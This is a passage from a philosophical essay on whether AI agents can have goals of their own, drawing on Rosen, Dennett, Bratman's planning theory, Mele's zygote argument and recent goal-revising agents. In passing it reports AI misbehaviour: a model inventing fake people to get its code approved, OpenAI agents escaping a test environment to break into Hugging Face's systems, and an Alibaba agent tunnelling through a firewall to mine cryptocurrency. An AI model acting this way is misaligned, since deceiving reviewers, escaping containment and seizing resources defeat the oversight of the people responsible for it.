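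Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho examined Rosen's proof in 2006 and concluded that it was wrong and that he had defined some of its central ideas badly. Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied that they had used the wrong definition of a mechanism. In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's circle in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical language for describing computations, in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. They argued that a computer could therefore, in principle, simulate this sort of closure.

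Mossio and colleagues also left Rosen's defenders a possible argument. They suggested that closure might not capture everything important about living systems, and that a richer definition might not be computable. Jaeger and colleagues favour a richer definition developed by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. In his model, a cell's components keep changing their form while the cell as a whole goes on making itself. Hofmeyr also points to what he calls the *starting problem*, which is that the processes in a cell produce one another, so none can begin until all are present.

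The starting problem shows that nobody can assemble a working cell by switching on its parts one at a time, but a programmer who simulates a cell can begin with all its parts in place. Changing forms would be a stronger obstacle if someone proved that no program could generate them, but our inability to predict them doesn't prove this. Rosen's conjecture is still too uncertain to support a conclusion about all possible machines.

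Even a successful proof would show only that no program can reproduce everything a cell might do. Finding what is relevant is just one of those things, and a program might still be able to do it, just as a spreadsheet can add up accounts even if no computer can model an accountant's body.

### What do language-model agents do with vague instructions?

By 2026, people commonly gave language-model agents tasks without saying what was relevant. A programmer might ask an agent to find out why a large program keeps crashing, without saying which of its thousands of files to read. Agents often succeed at such tasks and don't get stuck as Dennett's robots did. When Mythos 5 invented several people to get its code approved, in the test that Fourie recounts, it had apparently picked up on a fact well outside the code, that people are easier to convince when several others seem to agree. This is a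 single anecdote, but Dreyfus thought nobody could list facts of this sort in advance.

Language models avoid the last robot's fate partly because of how they work. That robot stored its knowledge as separate statements and had to derive each consequence before it could dismiss it. A language model's training adjusts how strongly each part of a text influences what comes next. When the model reads about a bomb on a wagon, the bomb has a large influence and most of the possible facts about wheels never come up. Dennett's story is a poor test of this because any large model has probably read it, but a tester can easily make up a new one with the same trap.

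Models also make mistakes about relevance. Goldstein and Levinstein worry that a small change of wording can throw a model off, which would mean the model is responding to something irrelevant. Such mistakes are evidence that models track relevance imperfectly, but people are also swayed by wording, so the mistakes don't support the claim that no algorithm can track relevance completely. The agents' successes don't refute that claim either, because Jaeger and colleagues can count every success as mimicry. But if mimicry can be good enough to find the fault in an unfamiliar program, we can no longer use their argument to predict what a machine will be unable to do.

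A more specific objection is that the agents borrow their framing from people. They learned from texts whose writers had already decided what was worth mentioning. Someone describing a ruined holiday, for example, mentions the rail strike but not the colour of the train seats. A model that learns from millions of such descriptions will learn that strikes matter to trips, even though no strike has ever mattered to the model itself.

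The objection is right about where much of the framing comes from, but borrowing doesn't by itself disqualify an agent. People get most of their sense of what matters from parents, teachers and books, and a bacterium inherits its own from its ancestors. A borrowed framing also has to be applied and, as Jaeger and colleagues say about rules of thumb, an agent can't use what it learned from past cases until it recognises which features of the new case are relevant. By their own reasoning, a model that applies what it has read to a new and different case has partly worked out what is relevant.

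Some programs learn what is relevant without any human text. AlphaZero learned which features of a Go position matter by playing against itself. Jaeger and colleagues would say that Go is a small world, because people had fixed the board and the rules. That is a fair reply about AlphaZero, but it is a different objection from the one that language models borrow their sense of relevance from human text. A critic who uses one objection against AlphaZero and the other against language models still needs a reason to think that no system could avoid both.

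The objection that the agent borrows its sense of relevance from people is more convincing when applied to what is relevant *for* the agent. People write a lot about what matters to travellers, so the trip agent can learn to avoid a flight that lands after the last train. It can learn much less from that writing about what would matter to a booking program, if anything does. When the agent judges that a fare is too high, it uses standards that people developed for their own money.

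## Can a system built and instructed by people have goals of its own?

People supplied the trip agent's standard for an expensive fare, wrote its request, trained its model and decided to create it in the first place. Some philosophers conclude from this that every goal such a system has really belongs to somebody else. This argument from design does not depend on whether machines can feel or how clever they are, so if it works, it applies to anything that people build for their own purposes.

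### The argument from design

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* discusses a program that monitors people's mental health. When the program cannot tell what a user means, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. Popa thinks we cannot explain this by how the software works alone. The program errs in that direction because its designers wanted people to seek help. It can learn for itself which remarks are warning signs and can set itself subgoals, but these still serve what the designers wanted.

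Popa accepts that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense, because they act by themselves and in accordance with a goal. But an animal's goals are survival and reproduction, whereas people choose an AI system's goals to solve human problems. Popa thinks the same would be true even of artificial organisms that had offspring. Scientists might design them to reproduce because that was cheaper than making each generation from scratch, and their reproduction would then serve the research project.

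Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a similar view through Aristotle. Aristotle thought that a natural thing, unlike an artefact, contains the source of its own characteristic changes. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, somebody has to put it back together. Fourie says that artefacts therefore have only a weak unity, which people impose from outside, and that AI systems are complicated artefacts. Chips make up a computer, the computer runs a model, and the model is part of a service that a company sells. People may impose a different end at each level, and those ends can conflict.

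This gives Fourie an answer to the objection that machines pursue goals their designers never chose. If you want to build a house, you need materials, a kind of need Aristotle called *hypothetical necessity*. Similarly, an agent with a long task and few resources may need to acquire more, although nobody told it to. Fourie thinks some unplanned subgoals follow from imposed ends in this way, while others arise by accident when training, a user's request and the surroundings combine in a way nobody foresaw. On this view, as in the football argument about subgoals, a machine can surprise its makers at every step and still have no end of its own.

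### Caused by people, changeable by people, or only for people?

The argument is persuasive partly because it combines three easily confused claims: that people caused the goal, that they can change it, and that it exists only for their sake.

People caused the trip agent's goals, but causing a goal doesn't make it yours. Parents who pay for violin lessons may be the reason their daughter wants to join an orchestra, but the desire is still hers.

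Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, points out that manufacturers and operators modify AI systems that don't fulfil their purpose, and takes this as further evidence that the systems are tools. The modifications are good evidence that people control the systems, but they don't show that the systems lack goals of their own. An antidepressant can restore a patient's wish to see her friends, and the wish is still hers even though a psychiatrist prescribed the drug.

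The argument depends on the claim that the goal exists only for people's sake, which does not follow from its other two claims. A couple might have a child so that somebody will take over the farm, but we cannot infer from this what she will want, or for whose sake she will want it.

Dennett's example of a vending machine does fit the claim. The machine was built to accept American quarters and goes to Panama, where some local coins have the same size, weight and metal. Its new owner picks it because it accepts those coins. Its function is now to detect Panamanian money, and an American quarter counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. A purpose that exists only for the users' sake can change whenever the users do. But suppose another company buys the trip agent to find out how much traffic airline websites can handle. The agent now has a new purpose, yet it keeps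 looking for flights under 900 euros until somebody changes its instructions.

What people use a system for can differ from what the system is trying to do. The program that kept collecting keys after its designer wanted it to stop was serving nobody's purpose. Popa treats such cases as failures of design. In one example, a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures a child, breaking a safety norm that its makers should have considered. This is a sensible criticism of the makers, but it covers only what the robot should have done and leaves open what it was aiming at.

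Popa mainly worries that if we ignore the human goals behind a machine, we may hold nobody responsible for the harm it does. But we can hold the makers responsible without denying that the machine has goals. If a dog bites a postman, for example, its owner may have to pay damages even though the dog acted entirely on its own goals.

### Where did people get their goals?

The usual reply to the argument from design is that people did not choose their deepest goals either. Natural selection gave them a liking for sugar and a tendency to look after their children, and their families and schools gave them many of their other goals. If goals that came from outside always belonged to somebody else, people would have hardly any of their own.

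Philosophers of biology have a precise account of how selection can give something a purpose without anyone intending it. In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. A heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound. Christopher Boorse objected with an example in which gas leaking from a hose knocks out the scientist who would have mended it. The leak is still there because it knocked the scientist out, but doing so isn't the leak's function.

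In 1984, Ruth Millikan avoided this problem by tying functions to copying. On her view, a heart's function is to pump because earlier hearts that pumped helped their owners leave descendants with similar hearts. The leak has no function because nothing has copied it for what it does. This *selected-effects* account also explains how a heart too deformed to pump can still have the function of pumping.

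Dennett used a story to apply the idea to whole organisms. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you plan to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Somebody might build a road through a fixed shelter, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and move away from danger. You will be asleep, so the robot has to make its own plans, some of which may take a century. It may compete or ally with other people's robots. It might even abandon you if another robot persuades it to serve some other cause.

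Several of Dennett's opponents held that any artefact, including this robot, has only *derived intentionality*, meaning that its internal states are about things, such as energy or danger, only because of the purposes of the people who made or use it. Dennett replied that the same reasoning applies to people, whose purposes are also derived but no less real. He drew on the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had described organisms as survival machines for their genes, which cannot protect themselves. People can ignore that job, for example by using contraception, but they exist only because of it. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) expressed surprise that philosophers had dismissed his suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

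Even if the biology is uncontroversial, it does not settle whether we exist "for" our genes as the robot exists for the sleeper, because genes, unlike the sleeper, do not want anything. Popa similarly points out that a trait only looks designed for a purpose, whereas people do design AI systems for purposes. Dennett agreed that natural selection has no foresight. Humans and designed systems therefore differ in independent origin, because nobody set our evolved goals.

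However, this difference does not show that a deliberately produced goal must belong to whoever produced it. Shepherds bred border collies to have a drive to round up sheep. When a collie acts on that drive by rounding up children in a park, the collie wants those children in a group, and no shepherd does. Popa could answer that a collie also has ordinary biological goals, but having them doesn't make its herding any less its own.

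Another reply to Dennett is that organisms maintain themselves, while the robot exists to maintain somebody else. But people could in principle build a robot that maintained itself, like the protocell made in a laboratory, so this objection depends on what present machines lack rather than on their having been designed.

Dretske answered Dennett differently. He thought the robot could not have purposes of its own when it left the workshop, but could acquire them by learning from its surroundings. He later denied that anything artificial could do this, but his earlier view fits better with his account of the rat.

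### A person made to order

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a human being with a designer, in a deterministic world where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which *zygote*, or fertilised egg, would grow into someone who will bring it about, and assembles that zygote in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later, Mary's son Ernie brings about the event by doing what he judges best after careful thought. He is mentally healthy and self-controlled, and nobody has coerced him.

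Mele's *zygote argument*, quoted in full in *Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2011), has two premises. The first is that Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible for anything, because of how Diana made his zygote. The second is that Ernie does not differ significantly in this respect from anyone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic world. If both premises are true, nobody in such a world is free or responsible. Mele does not accept this conclusion because he is undecided about the first premise.

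Although the argument concerns freedom and responsibility, we can also ask whose goal Ernie is pursuing. Suppose the act is opening a bakery. Ernie gets up at four every morning to bake and would be miserable if the shop closed. It is very hard to believe that the bakery is Diana's goal and not his just because she designed him. Someone could doubt that Ernie deserves any credit for the bakery and still accept that he wants it.

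A defender of the argument from design might say that Ernie is different because he has feelings and needs. He is different in that way, but those are facts about what he is like now, and a machine could have or lack them whether or not anyone designed it. The defender also can't assume that Ernie has no goals of his own and extend that conclusion to machines. Mele expects supporters of his first premise to say that Diana made Ernie act as he does much as designers program a robot's responses, so using Ernie to show that robots have no goals of their own would be circular.

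The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes two ways to resist arguments of this kind: insist that the designed person is free after all, or find a relevant difference between that person and everyone else.

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, takes the first way. He imagines that John and Mary conceive Ernie by accident because their contraception fails. Their intentions clearly don't affect whether Ernie is responsible for what he does thirty years later. Fischer thinks the same would hold if they had wanted a baby, or had even intended him to perform that very act. In another version, a robot with no goals implants the zygote because a random-number generator has produced a 1. Fischer cannot see what difference it would make if Diana did the same job with detailed plans for Ernie's future. He thinks the basis of responsibility is "more 'local'"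 and lies in how Ernie comes to act at the time. But he admits that someone who starts with Diana can reason in the opposite direction, and he calls the result a stalemate.

Kearns asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If the answer is determinism, only people who already think determinism rules out freedom will accept the first premise. If Diana's planning is part of the answer, Ernie differs from ordinary people and the second premise fails. Kearns suggests that her planning might matter because it makes Ernie a tool of another agent. This is close to the central idea of the argument from design, but an agent can be someone's tool and still have its own aims, as employees do when a company uses them to make money.

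### Does history decide whose goal it is?

According to *historical* accounts, whether a goal is someone's own depends partly on how they came to have it, while according to *structural* accounts it depends only on how they are organised now.

Brainwashing provides the strongest support for the historical answer. Suppose a hypnotist gives a woman a lasting wish to leave him her savings and alters her other values so that she approves of the wish. Her state of mind might now match that of a woman who decided to leave her savings to an old friend, but the hypnotized woman does not seem to have made the wish her own. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's historical view to machines. They argue that having been engineered would undermine robots' autonomy even if they had all the capacities that moral agents usually need.

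The hypnotist, however, overrode values that the woman already had. When engineers first train a model, no earlier agent exists whose values they could override. For a similar reason, Mele hesitates to say that Diana manipulates Ernie in his own example, because Ernie did not exist when she made the zygote. Brainwashing therefore supports a narrower condition, that a goal is not an agent's own if somebody installed it by bypassing values the agent already had. Under that condition, a newly trained system could still have goals of its own.

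Retraining is more like what the hypnotist did. If a system already had goals of its own, engineers who replaced them might leave it with goals that were less its own. Rehak treats the power to modify a machine as a sign that the machine is a tool, but on this view, using that power could help make the machine a tool.

A goal's history determines whether it has an independent origin. History matters much less to whether the goal guides the system from within or whether the system has a stake in it, since neither depends on who set the goal. The two answers conflict mainly over authorship, because some philosophers think that endorsing a desire is enough to make it one's own, while others think it also matters where the endorsement came from.

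### Berkich's defence of machine intentions

In 1981, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that computers cannot act, because acting requires intentions and an intention requires the thought "I shall do this". No description of oneself can replace that "I", because a person may not realise that the description fits them. Oedipus, for example, could demand that somebody find the killer of King Laius because he did not realise that he was the killer. Baker thought that a machine has only third-person information and no amount of it could produce a first-person thought.

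In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. A caveman who stopped to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" might be caught before he could climb it. Berkich prefers Davidson's causal account, which requires the agent to have a belief about itself but not to think of itself as "I". Baker later moved in this direction, allowing that a dog can reason from its own point of view about where it buried a bone without having any concept of itself.

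Berkich also thinks Baker's picture of programming is too simple. He compares it to a wind-up toy car that steers by notches on a plastic disk, so whoever cuts the notches decides the route. A machine that learns is more like a car that cuts new notches when it meets an obstacle. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity received their destinations from mission control, but they mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort", and concedes that it would take further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

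Berkich's rover example is a good reply to the claim that a machine's intentions can contain only what a programmer put there, because nobody on Earth intended the rover to go to the left of a particular rock. But mission control chose the destination, so a supporter of Popa could accept everything Berkich says about routes. The rovers are better evidence that machines can form intentions than that machines have final goals of their own.

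### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, without being told to, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

An essay in Social Europe argues that the incident shows how little agency these systems have. It defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposes a simple test: whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The agents went to extraordinary lengths to complete their tasks, although many were impossible to solve as instructed. According to the essay, real agents would have questioned the tasks and would have broken out to be free. People also obey absurd orders, but unlike these systems, they have to overcome their own judgement or discomfort to do so.

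Some of the agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. The essay dismisses this as statistical variation, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in during others. But people are inconsistent too, and someone who refuses to lie for a colleague on Monday may give in on Friday. It matters more what the refusals depended on. If they became more common when the likely harm was greater, and stayed about as common when only the wording changed, the models would be responding to a reason. If the refusals were unrelated to the harm, the essay would be right to discount them. Discounting them without some such check means treating obedience as evidence that a system has no goals of its own while giving refusal no weight.

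The refusal test also doesn't cover every sense of "own". A bacterium cannot refuse anything, yet it arguably has more of a stake in what it does than the trip agent has. And a system with its own goals might not want freedom. The test is most useful for deciding whether a system is the author of its goals, because refusing a task on one's own grounds involves assessing it. Even then, a critic could object that training supplied those grounds, and a defender could reply that upbringing does the same for people.

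*Goals Without Authors*, a post by the AI safety non-profit LawZero, offers a second reading. It does not discuss the Hugging Face incident, but it describes what LawZero calls *implicit agency*, which is goal-directed behaviour that designers did not specify. LawZero thinks that a model picks up goals from the human writing it learns to imitate, and that reinforcement learning then makes it act more like a coherent agent. In one of the post's examples, researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had opened a connection through the company's firewall and used its processors to mine cryptocurrency.

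On this reading, the agents at Hugging Face may have been pursuing both their assigned task and something they had picked up in training, such as a general drive to score well. According to the Social Europe essay itself, earlier training had reinforced the hacking. People would still have caused such a drive by writing the texts and setting the rewards, but nobody would have chosen it as a goal.

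The incident alone doesn't show which reading is right, because an agent devoted to its assignment and an agent with a learned drive to score well could both have acted this way. Experimenters could test this with a similar task in which breaking into the other company's systems would raise the score but plainly defeat the purpose of the assignment. Agents that only served the assignment would leave those systems alone, while agents with the drive to score well would be more likely to break in.

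The incident does count against one version of the argument from design, which holds that an AI system's goals always overlap with human interests. OpenAI wanted to measure what its agents could do, and did not want them to attack another company. Whatever the agents were aiming at, it led them to do something that served nobody's purpose. If LawZero's reading is correct, they also had a goal that nobody intended to give them, so the goal would have an independent origin in a limited sense. That would not show that they had any stake in achieving it.

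## What does an agent need to write and revise its own plans?

Even if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had picked up a goal nobody intended, they may not have thought it over and decided to keep it. An agent has authorship of a goal only if it can assess, adopt and revise it. People do much of this by making plans. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers turned the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan into a design for computer programs.

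### Bratman's theory of plans

In a 1987 book, Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. A woman may want to spend a week in Lisbon and also want to spend that week painting her kitchen. Once she intends to go to Lisbon, she has settled the question and can start thinking about how to get there.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied this theory to machines. They pointed out that the longer an agent thinks, the more likely the world is to change in a way that invalidates its conclusions. An agent that compared all its options again at every moment would get very little done.

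Plans reduce how much an agent has to think. They are *partial*, so the woman can decide to fly on 12 May without deciding how she will reach the airport or what she will do on her second afternoon. Settling such details early would often waste time, since circumstances may change. But she has to fill the gaps before it is too late, so she must still work out how to carry out her plan. To do that, she can think about trains and taxis instead of everything she could do that morning.

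Her plan also filters out options that conflict with it. If a friend invites her to dinner at home on 13 May, she can decline without comparing the dinner with the trip. Which options conflict with a plan depends on how much of it she has filled in. If she plans to buy a book, she can still spend all her cash at lunch, unless her plan includes paying for the book in cash.

Finally, plans resist reconsideration. If the woman reopened the question whenever she read about another city, having a plan would save her no deliberation. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bratman regards such requirements as demands of practical rationality, so someone who drops a plan for no special reason is reasoning badly.

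However, an agent shouldn't stick to a plan whatever happens. Bratman and colleagues therefore added a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it conflicts with the plan. They illustrate this with a repair robot called Rosie, which brings a new picture tube to fix a dead screen and finds that somebody has just turned the contrast down. Reconsidering is worthwhile here, because turning a knob is much cheaper than replacing a tube. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube can be repaired and works out that this would be slightly better than replacing it, but the comparison takes so long that Rosie would have done better to follow the original plan.

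No override can avoid every such mistake. If an agent could always tell from a quick check that further thought would lead to a worthwhile change, it could skip the thinking and make the change. How often an agent should reconsider also depends on how fast its surroundings change. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. Agents that always finished what they had started did better when the grid changed slowly, while those that reconsidered at every clock tick did better when it changed very fast.

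Cariani also distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. Suppose you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near home. You reconsider the plan if you reopen the question of where to go. You revise it only if you choose the concert, and then you have to change the rest of the plan to fit, such as by cancelling the hotel.

### Belief-desire-intention programs

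Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe programs built on this theory. Such a program stores *beliefs*, which are its information about its surroundings, *desires*, which are the objectives it could pursue, and *intentions*, which are the courses of action it has committed itself to. Its beliefs may be no more than entries in a database. The program learns of changes in the world as events, from which it can update its beliefs, and it repeats the following loop:

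1. Read the waiting events and list the options they raise.
2. Deliberate, and choose some of the options.
3. Add the chosen options to its intentions.
4. Carry out an action if an intention calls for one now.
5. Collect any new events from outside.
6. Drop the desires and intentions that it has achieved or that have become impossible.

If the trip agent worked this way, an airline's cancellation notice would arrive as an event. The agent would list the other flights that day, choose one, form the intention to take it, and then book it. It would also drop its intention to take the cancelled flight, because that would no longer be possible.

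Rao and Georgeff let the program's users decide how firmly it should keep its intentions. A *blindly committed* program rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with what it has decided to do. A *single-minded* program accepts new beliefs and drops an intention if they give it grounds to. An *open-minded* program also lets changes in its desires overturn its intentions. Their main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. The part of OASIS that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to an order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next aircraft could arrive on time, even if a change in the wind had made a different order slightly better.

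The theory behind these programs limits what they can revise. Rao and Georgeff say that an agent "has no direct control over its beliefs and desires", and so can commit itself only to intentions. An open-minded program will abandon a plan when its desires change, but it doesn't decide to change them. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust its own filter override, making it harder to trigger if the agent was wasting time on deliberation and easier if it was missing opportunities. Such an agent would be improving how it plans, but someone else would have decided to judge its planning by wasted time and missed opportunities.

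### From a cancelled flight to a trip that should not happen

An agent can revise a step, a plan, its assigned task, or the values it uses to judge tasks. The trip to Lisbon can illustrate all four.

Suppose an agent is asked to plan a trip of three nights in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros. If the airline cancels the nine o'clock flight and the agent books the eleven o'clock one, it has revised a *step*, and the rest of the plan can stay the same. If a strike closes the airport for two days, the agent has to revise the *plan*. It may move the trip to the following week, which means finding a different hotel and checking the total cost again. The request is the same in both cases.

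Now suppose the agent reads in the traveller's messages that she is going to Lisbon for her sister's wedding, and that the wedding has moved to Porto. If it looks for hotels in Porto instead, it has revised the *task*. To see that the task needs changing, the agent has to judge it by its purpose. Whether the agent has permission to change the task is a separate question, and it would be sensible to ask her first.

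Finally, suppose the messages show that the traveller has measles and means to fly anyway. The agent now has reason to think the trip should not happen, and it declines to book it. This is a more serious step than switching to Porto, but the agent can take it without revising its *values*. It may have applied a value it already had, such as not helping people to harm others. It would be revising its values if it had always put a client's wishes above any harm short of a crime, came to think because of this case that it had been giving strangers too little weight, and treated later clients differently as a result.

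An agent can therefore refuse a task without being the author of the values behind its refusal. This is a weakness in the Social Europe essay's refusal test, because a refusal shows at most that the agent can judge tasks. It doesn't show whether the agent can change the standard it uses to judge them.

The agent judges a step by whether it serves the plan, a plan by whether it achieves the task, and a task by the agent's own values. Belief-desire-intention programs revise steps and plans very well, but the only change they make to tasks is to give up on impossible ones.

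### What makes a revision the agent's own?

Values can also change without the agent revising them. A head injury might make a man stop caring about strangers, or engineers might change the trip agent's values by retraining its model.

Frankfurt's explanation begins with desires about desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so when he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt contrasted him with a *wanton*, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. A wanton can still reason about how to get what he wants, and a belief-desire-intention program is much like a very capable wanton. On Frankfurt's view, a change in the trip agent's values would be the agent's own if it wanted to act on the new values rather than the old ones, and changed for that reason.

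The philosopher Christine Korsgaard required more than a desire that approves of another desire. According to her account of *self-constitution*, an action belongs to a person only if it comes from her as a whole and not from some impulse in her. People achieve this unity by governing themselves with principles that they could accept as laws. Choosing and following these principles is how someone becomes a unified agent, so there is no finished self beforehand that chooses them. If the trip agent refused to book a flight for one infectious client but booked one for the next, and could cite no difference between them, Korsgaard could say that no single agent had made both decisions.

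Her account has trouble with bad choices. If acting on sound principles is what unifies a person, then someone who acts wrongly has failed to unify herself, and her action seems less her own. McDonald objects that on this view people bear too little responsibility for their immoral or imprudent actions, and prefers Frankfurt's approach. The objection also applies to machines. If an agent reviewed its values carefully and adopted worse ones, it would be strange to say it had no part in the change.

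In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) are more interested in whether a machine's ends are good. They respond to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who criticised the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, since people rarely manage to specify exactly what they want. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about people's objectives and try to learn them. Such a machine could work out that the traveller now needs to be in Porto.

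Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, because people sometimes want things that are pointless or bad. They argue that a machine should respond to normative reasons for adopting an end, and that it isn't really intelligent if it doesn't do what there is good reason to do, however well it satisfies people's preferences. They don't claim that machines could be autonomous in Kant's sense, which requires a kind of freedom that machines may never have.

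Their requirement does not replace Frankfurt's, because a person can be fully the author of a bad ideal. But it helps explain what is missing in the head injury case. The injury would have changed the man's values in the same way whatever the reasons for or against the change. A revision is more plausibly an agent's own if it results from the agent's own assessment, and if different reasons would have led to a different assessment.

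### Where did the standard come from?

When the trip agent revises a value, it has to judge that value by some standard, which presumably came from its training. To revise that standard, it needs another. Frankfurt's account has the same problem. If a desire is mine because I approve of it through a higher desire, we can ask what makes the higher desire mine, and so on without end.

Frankfurt replied that the series can stop when a person is *wholehearted*, an idea that Greenspan explains he introduced to avoid appealing to ever higher desires. A person with a clear and undivided commitment doesn't need a further desire to approve of it, just as someone who has checked a sum and has no doubts about the answer doesn't need to check the checking. This argument is convincing for someone who could have had doubts. But the hypnotised woman who wants to leave the hypnotist her savings may be wholehearted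 too. A program that cannot doubt anything would also be wholehearted automatically.

Another reply is that a standard might pass its own test. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman asks whether a planning agent would keep the norms of planning, such as keeping one's plans consistent and stable over time, after reflecting on them. It might, because an agent that gave up consistency would find it hard to carry out any decision, including the decision to give it up. But passing its own test isn't enough by itself to justify a standard, since "Always believe what this book says" also passes if the book contains that rule.

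The best reply to the regress is that an agent doesn't need a highest standard. It can question one value while relying on the others, then use the result to question one of those. A man whose parents taught him both thrift and kindness may decide that he has been too thrifty with his friends, and later decide that kindness doesn't require him to lend money to a gambler. He began with values he didn't choose, as everyone does, including Ernie, whom Diana designed before his birth. But he is partly the author of the values he ends up with. The regress shows only that no agent can be the author of everything it values.

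A machine could fail to meet even this condition if it could not change some of its values. The trip agent cannot normally change the numbers in its own network. It can write "Give more weight to strangers" in its notes and act on this in later sessions, but training produced both its tendency to follow its notes and its judgement of what to write in them. People have similar limits, since nobody can stop disliking pain by deciding to. The question is how much the agent can change its own values and tendencies by thinking about them.

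### Programs that invent their own tasks

From about 2019, Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues in France built programs that generated their own goals. The researchers called these programs *autotelic* agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". One program controlled a simulated robot arm and practised whichever kind of task it was improving at fastest, so it moved on from tasks it had mastered and didn't waste time on impossible ones. In a later project, a simulated partner described in words what the program had just done, and the program recombined the words to make new goals. After a description of growing an animal, for example, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant.

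These programs chose their own particular tasks, so they did more than a belief-desire-intention program that only gives up on impossible tasks. However, their designers had decided that a task was worth choosing if it led to learning, or that new combinations of words were worth trying. The designers had also chosen the simulated worlds and the ways of describing them, which limited what the programs could aim at. The designers therefore still determined mainly what the programs valued, and the programs could not evaluate whether learning to move a block was worthwhile.

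Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, treat initial goals of this kind as normal. They hold that every autonomous system begins with goals from its designer, or metaphorically from nature, and that agents are the systems that develop further goals while pursuing them. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may then try to open everything else it finds. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but they saw promise in a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on ChatGPT. Each character began with a one-paragraph identity, such as John Lin, a pharmacist who "loves to help people", and then made plans that drew on its growing memories.

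This is a sensible account of how new goals arise, and it explains why having a designer doesn't rule them out. But the monkey can develop a new goal without reconsidering any old one. If the simulated pharmacist started a free clinic because he loved helping people, he would have a new project but still would not have asked whether helping people was worth doing.

### Is a loop that revises its goal enough?

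Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, claims that recent AI agents go beyond carrying out fixed objectives, and calls their ability to generate and regulate goals *synthetic teleology*. The central idea is a control loop that changes the goal as well as the action. In simplified form, it has two parts:

gap = Eval(goal, situation)

new goal = *f*(goal, situation, gap, constraints)

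Eval measures how far the situation is from the goal, and *f* is a rule for updating the goal. The constraints include budgets, safety rules and an organisation's policies. In Haidemariam's example, an agent starts with the goal of writing a survey of AI agents in finance but finds very few papers, so the gap is large. The rule changes the goal to a general survey of AI agents with a section on finance. Haidemariam says the system has thereby revised its own objective, and that this separates synthetic teleology from ordinary optimisation.

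The agent has revised its task, as the trip agent would if it replaced Lisbon with Porto, but the equations for the loop don't specify Eval, *f* or the type of constraint, which must all come from elsewhere. Haidemariam says that agents can adjust their criteria for success, and suggests that a program for editing goals could also change those criteria. But the equations don't show how the program would do this, or what would make the new criteria better than the old ones.

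A slightly more complicated thermostat shows why the loop is not enough for authorship. Suppose that when a room stays below 20 degrees for an hour, a second circuit lowers the setting by one degree, but never below 15. The device measures the gap between its goal and the situation and revises the goal within a constraint, so it fits both equations. Yet it seems no more the author of its goals than an ordinary thermostat is. Haidemariam could reply that AI agents have much richer goals and can reflect on their own performance. That is true, but then those features, rather than the loop, would make the difference.

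Haidemariam also proposes ways to measure purposiveness from an agent's records. *Teleological coherence*, for instance, is high if the agent changes its goal more when the gap is larger and these changes make the gap smaller. But an agent can always make the gap smaller by choosing an easier goal. If the trip agent couldn't find a trip for under 900 euros, it could change its goal to finding out whether such a trip existed, and succeed at once. To revise a goal well, an agent has to preserve what mattered about the original or give a reason for abandoning it, and teleological coherence doesn't measure whether it does either.

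Haidemariam calls these goals intrinsic, but only in the sense that the goal is a variable inside the system's own regulation. This is close to internal guidance. It doesn't imply that anything matters to the system, and Haidemariam denies that such systems are conscious.

### Do language models already respond to reasons?

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) makes the more ambitious claim that current language models arguably already show *weak reasons-responsiveness*, a condition she takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets this condition if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would act on that reason. Sekatskaya is a functionalist, who thinks that a state is mental because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of.

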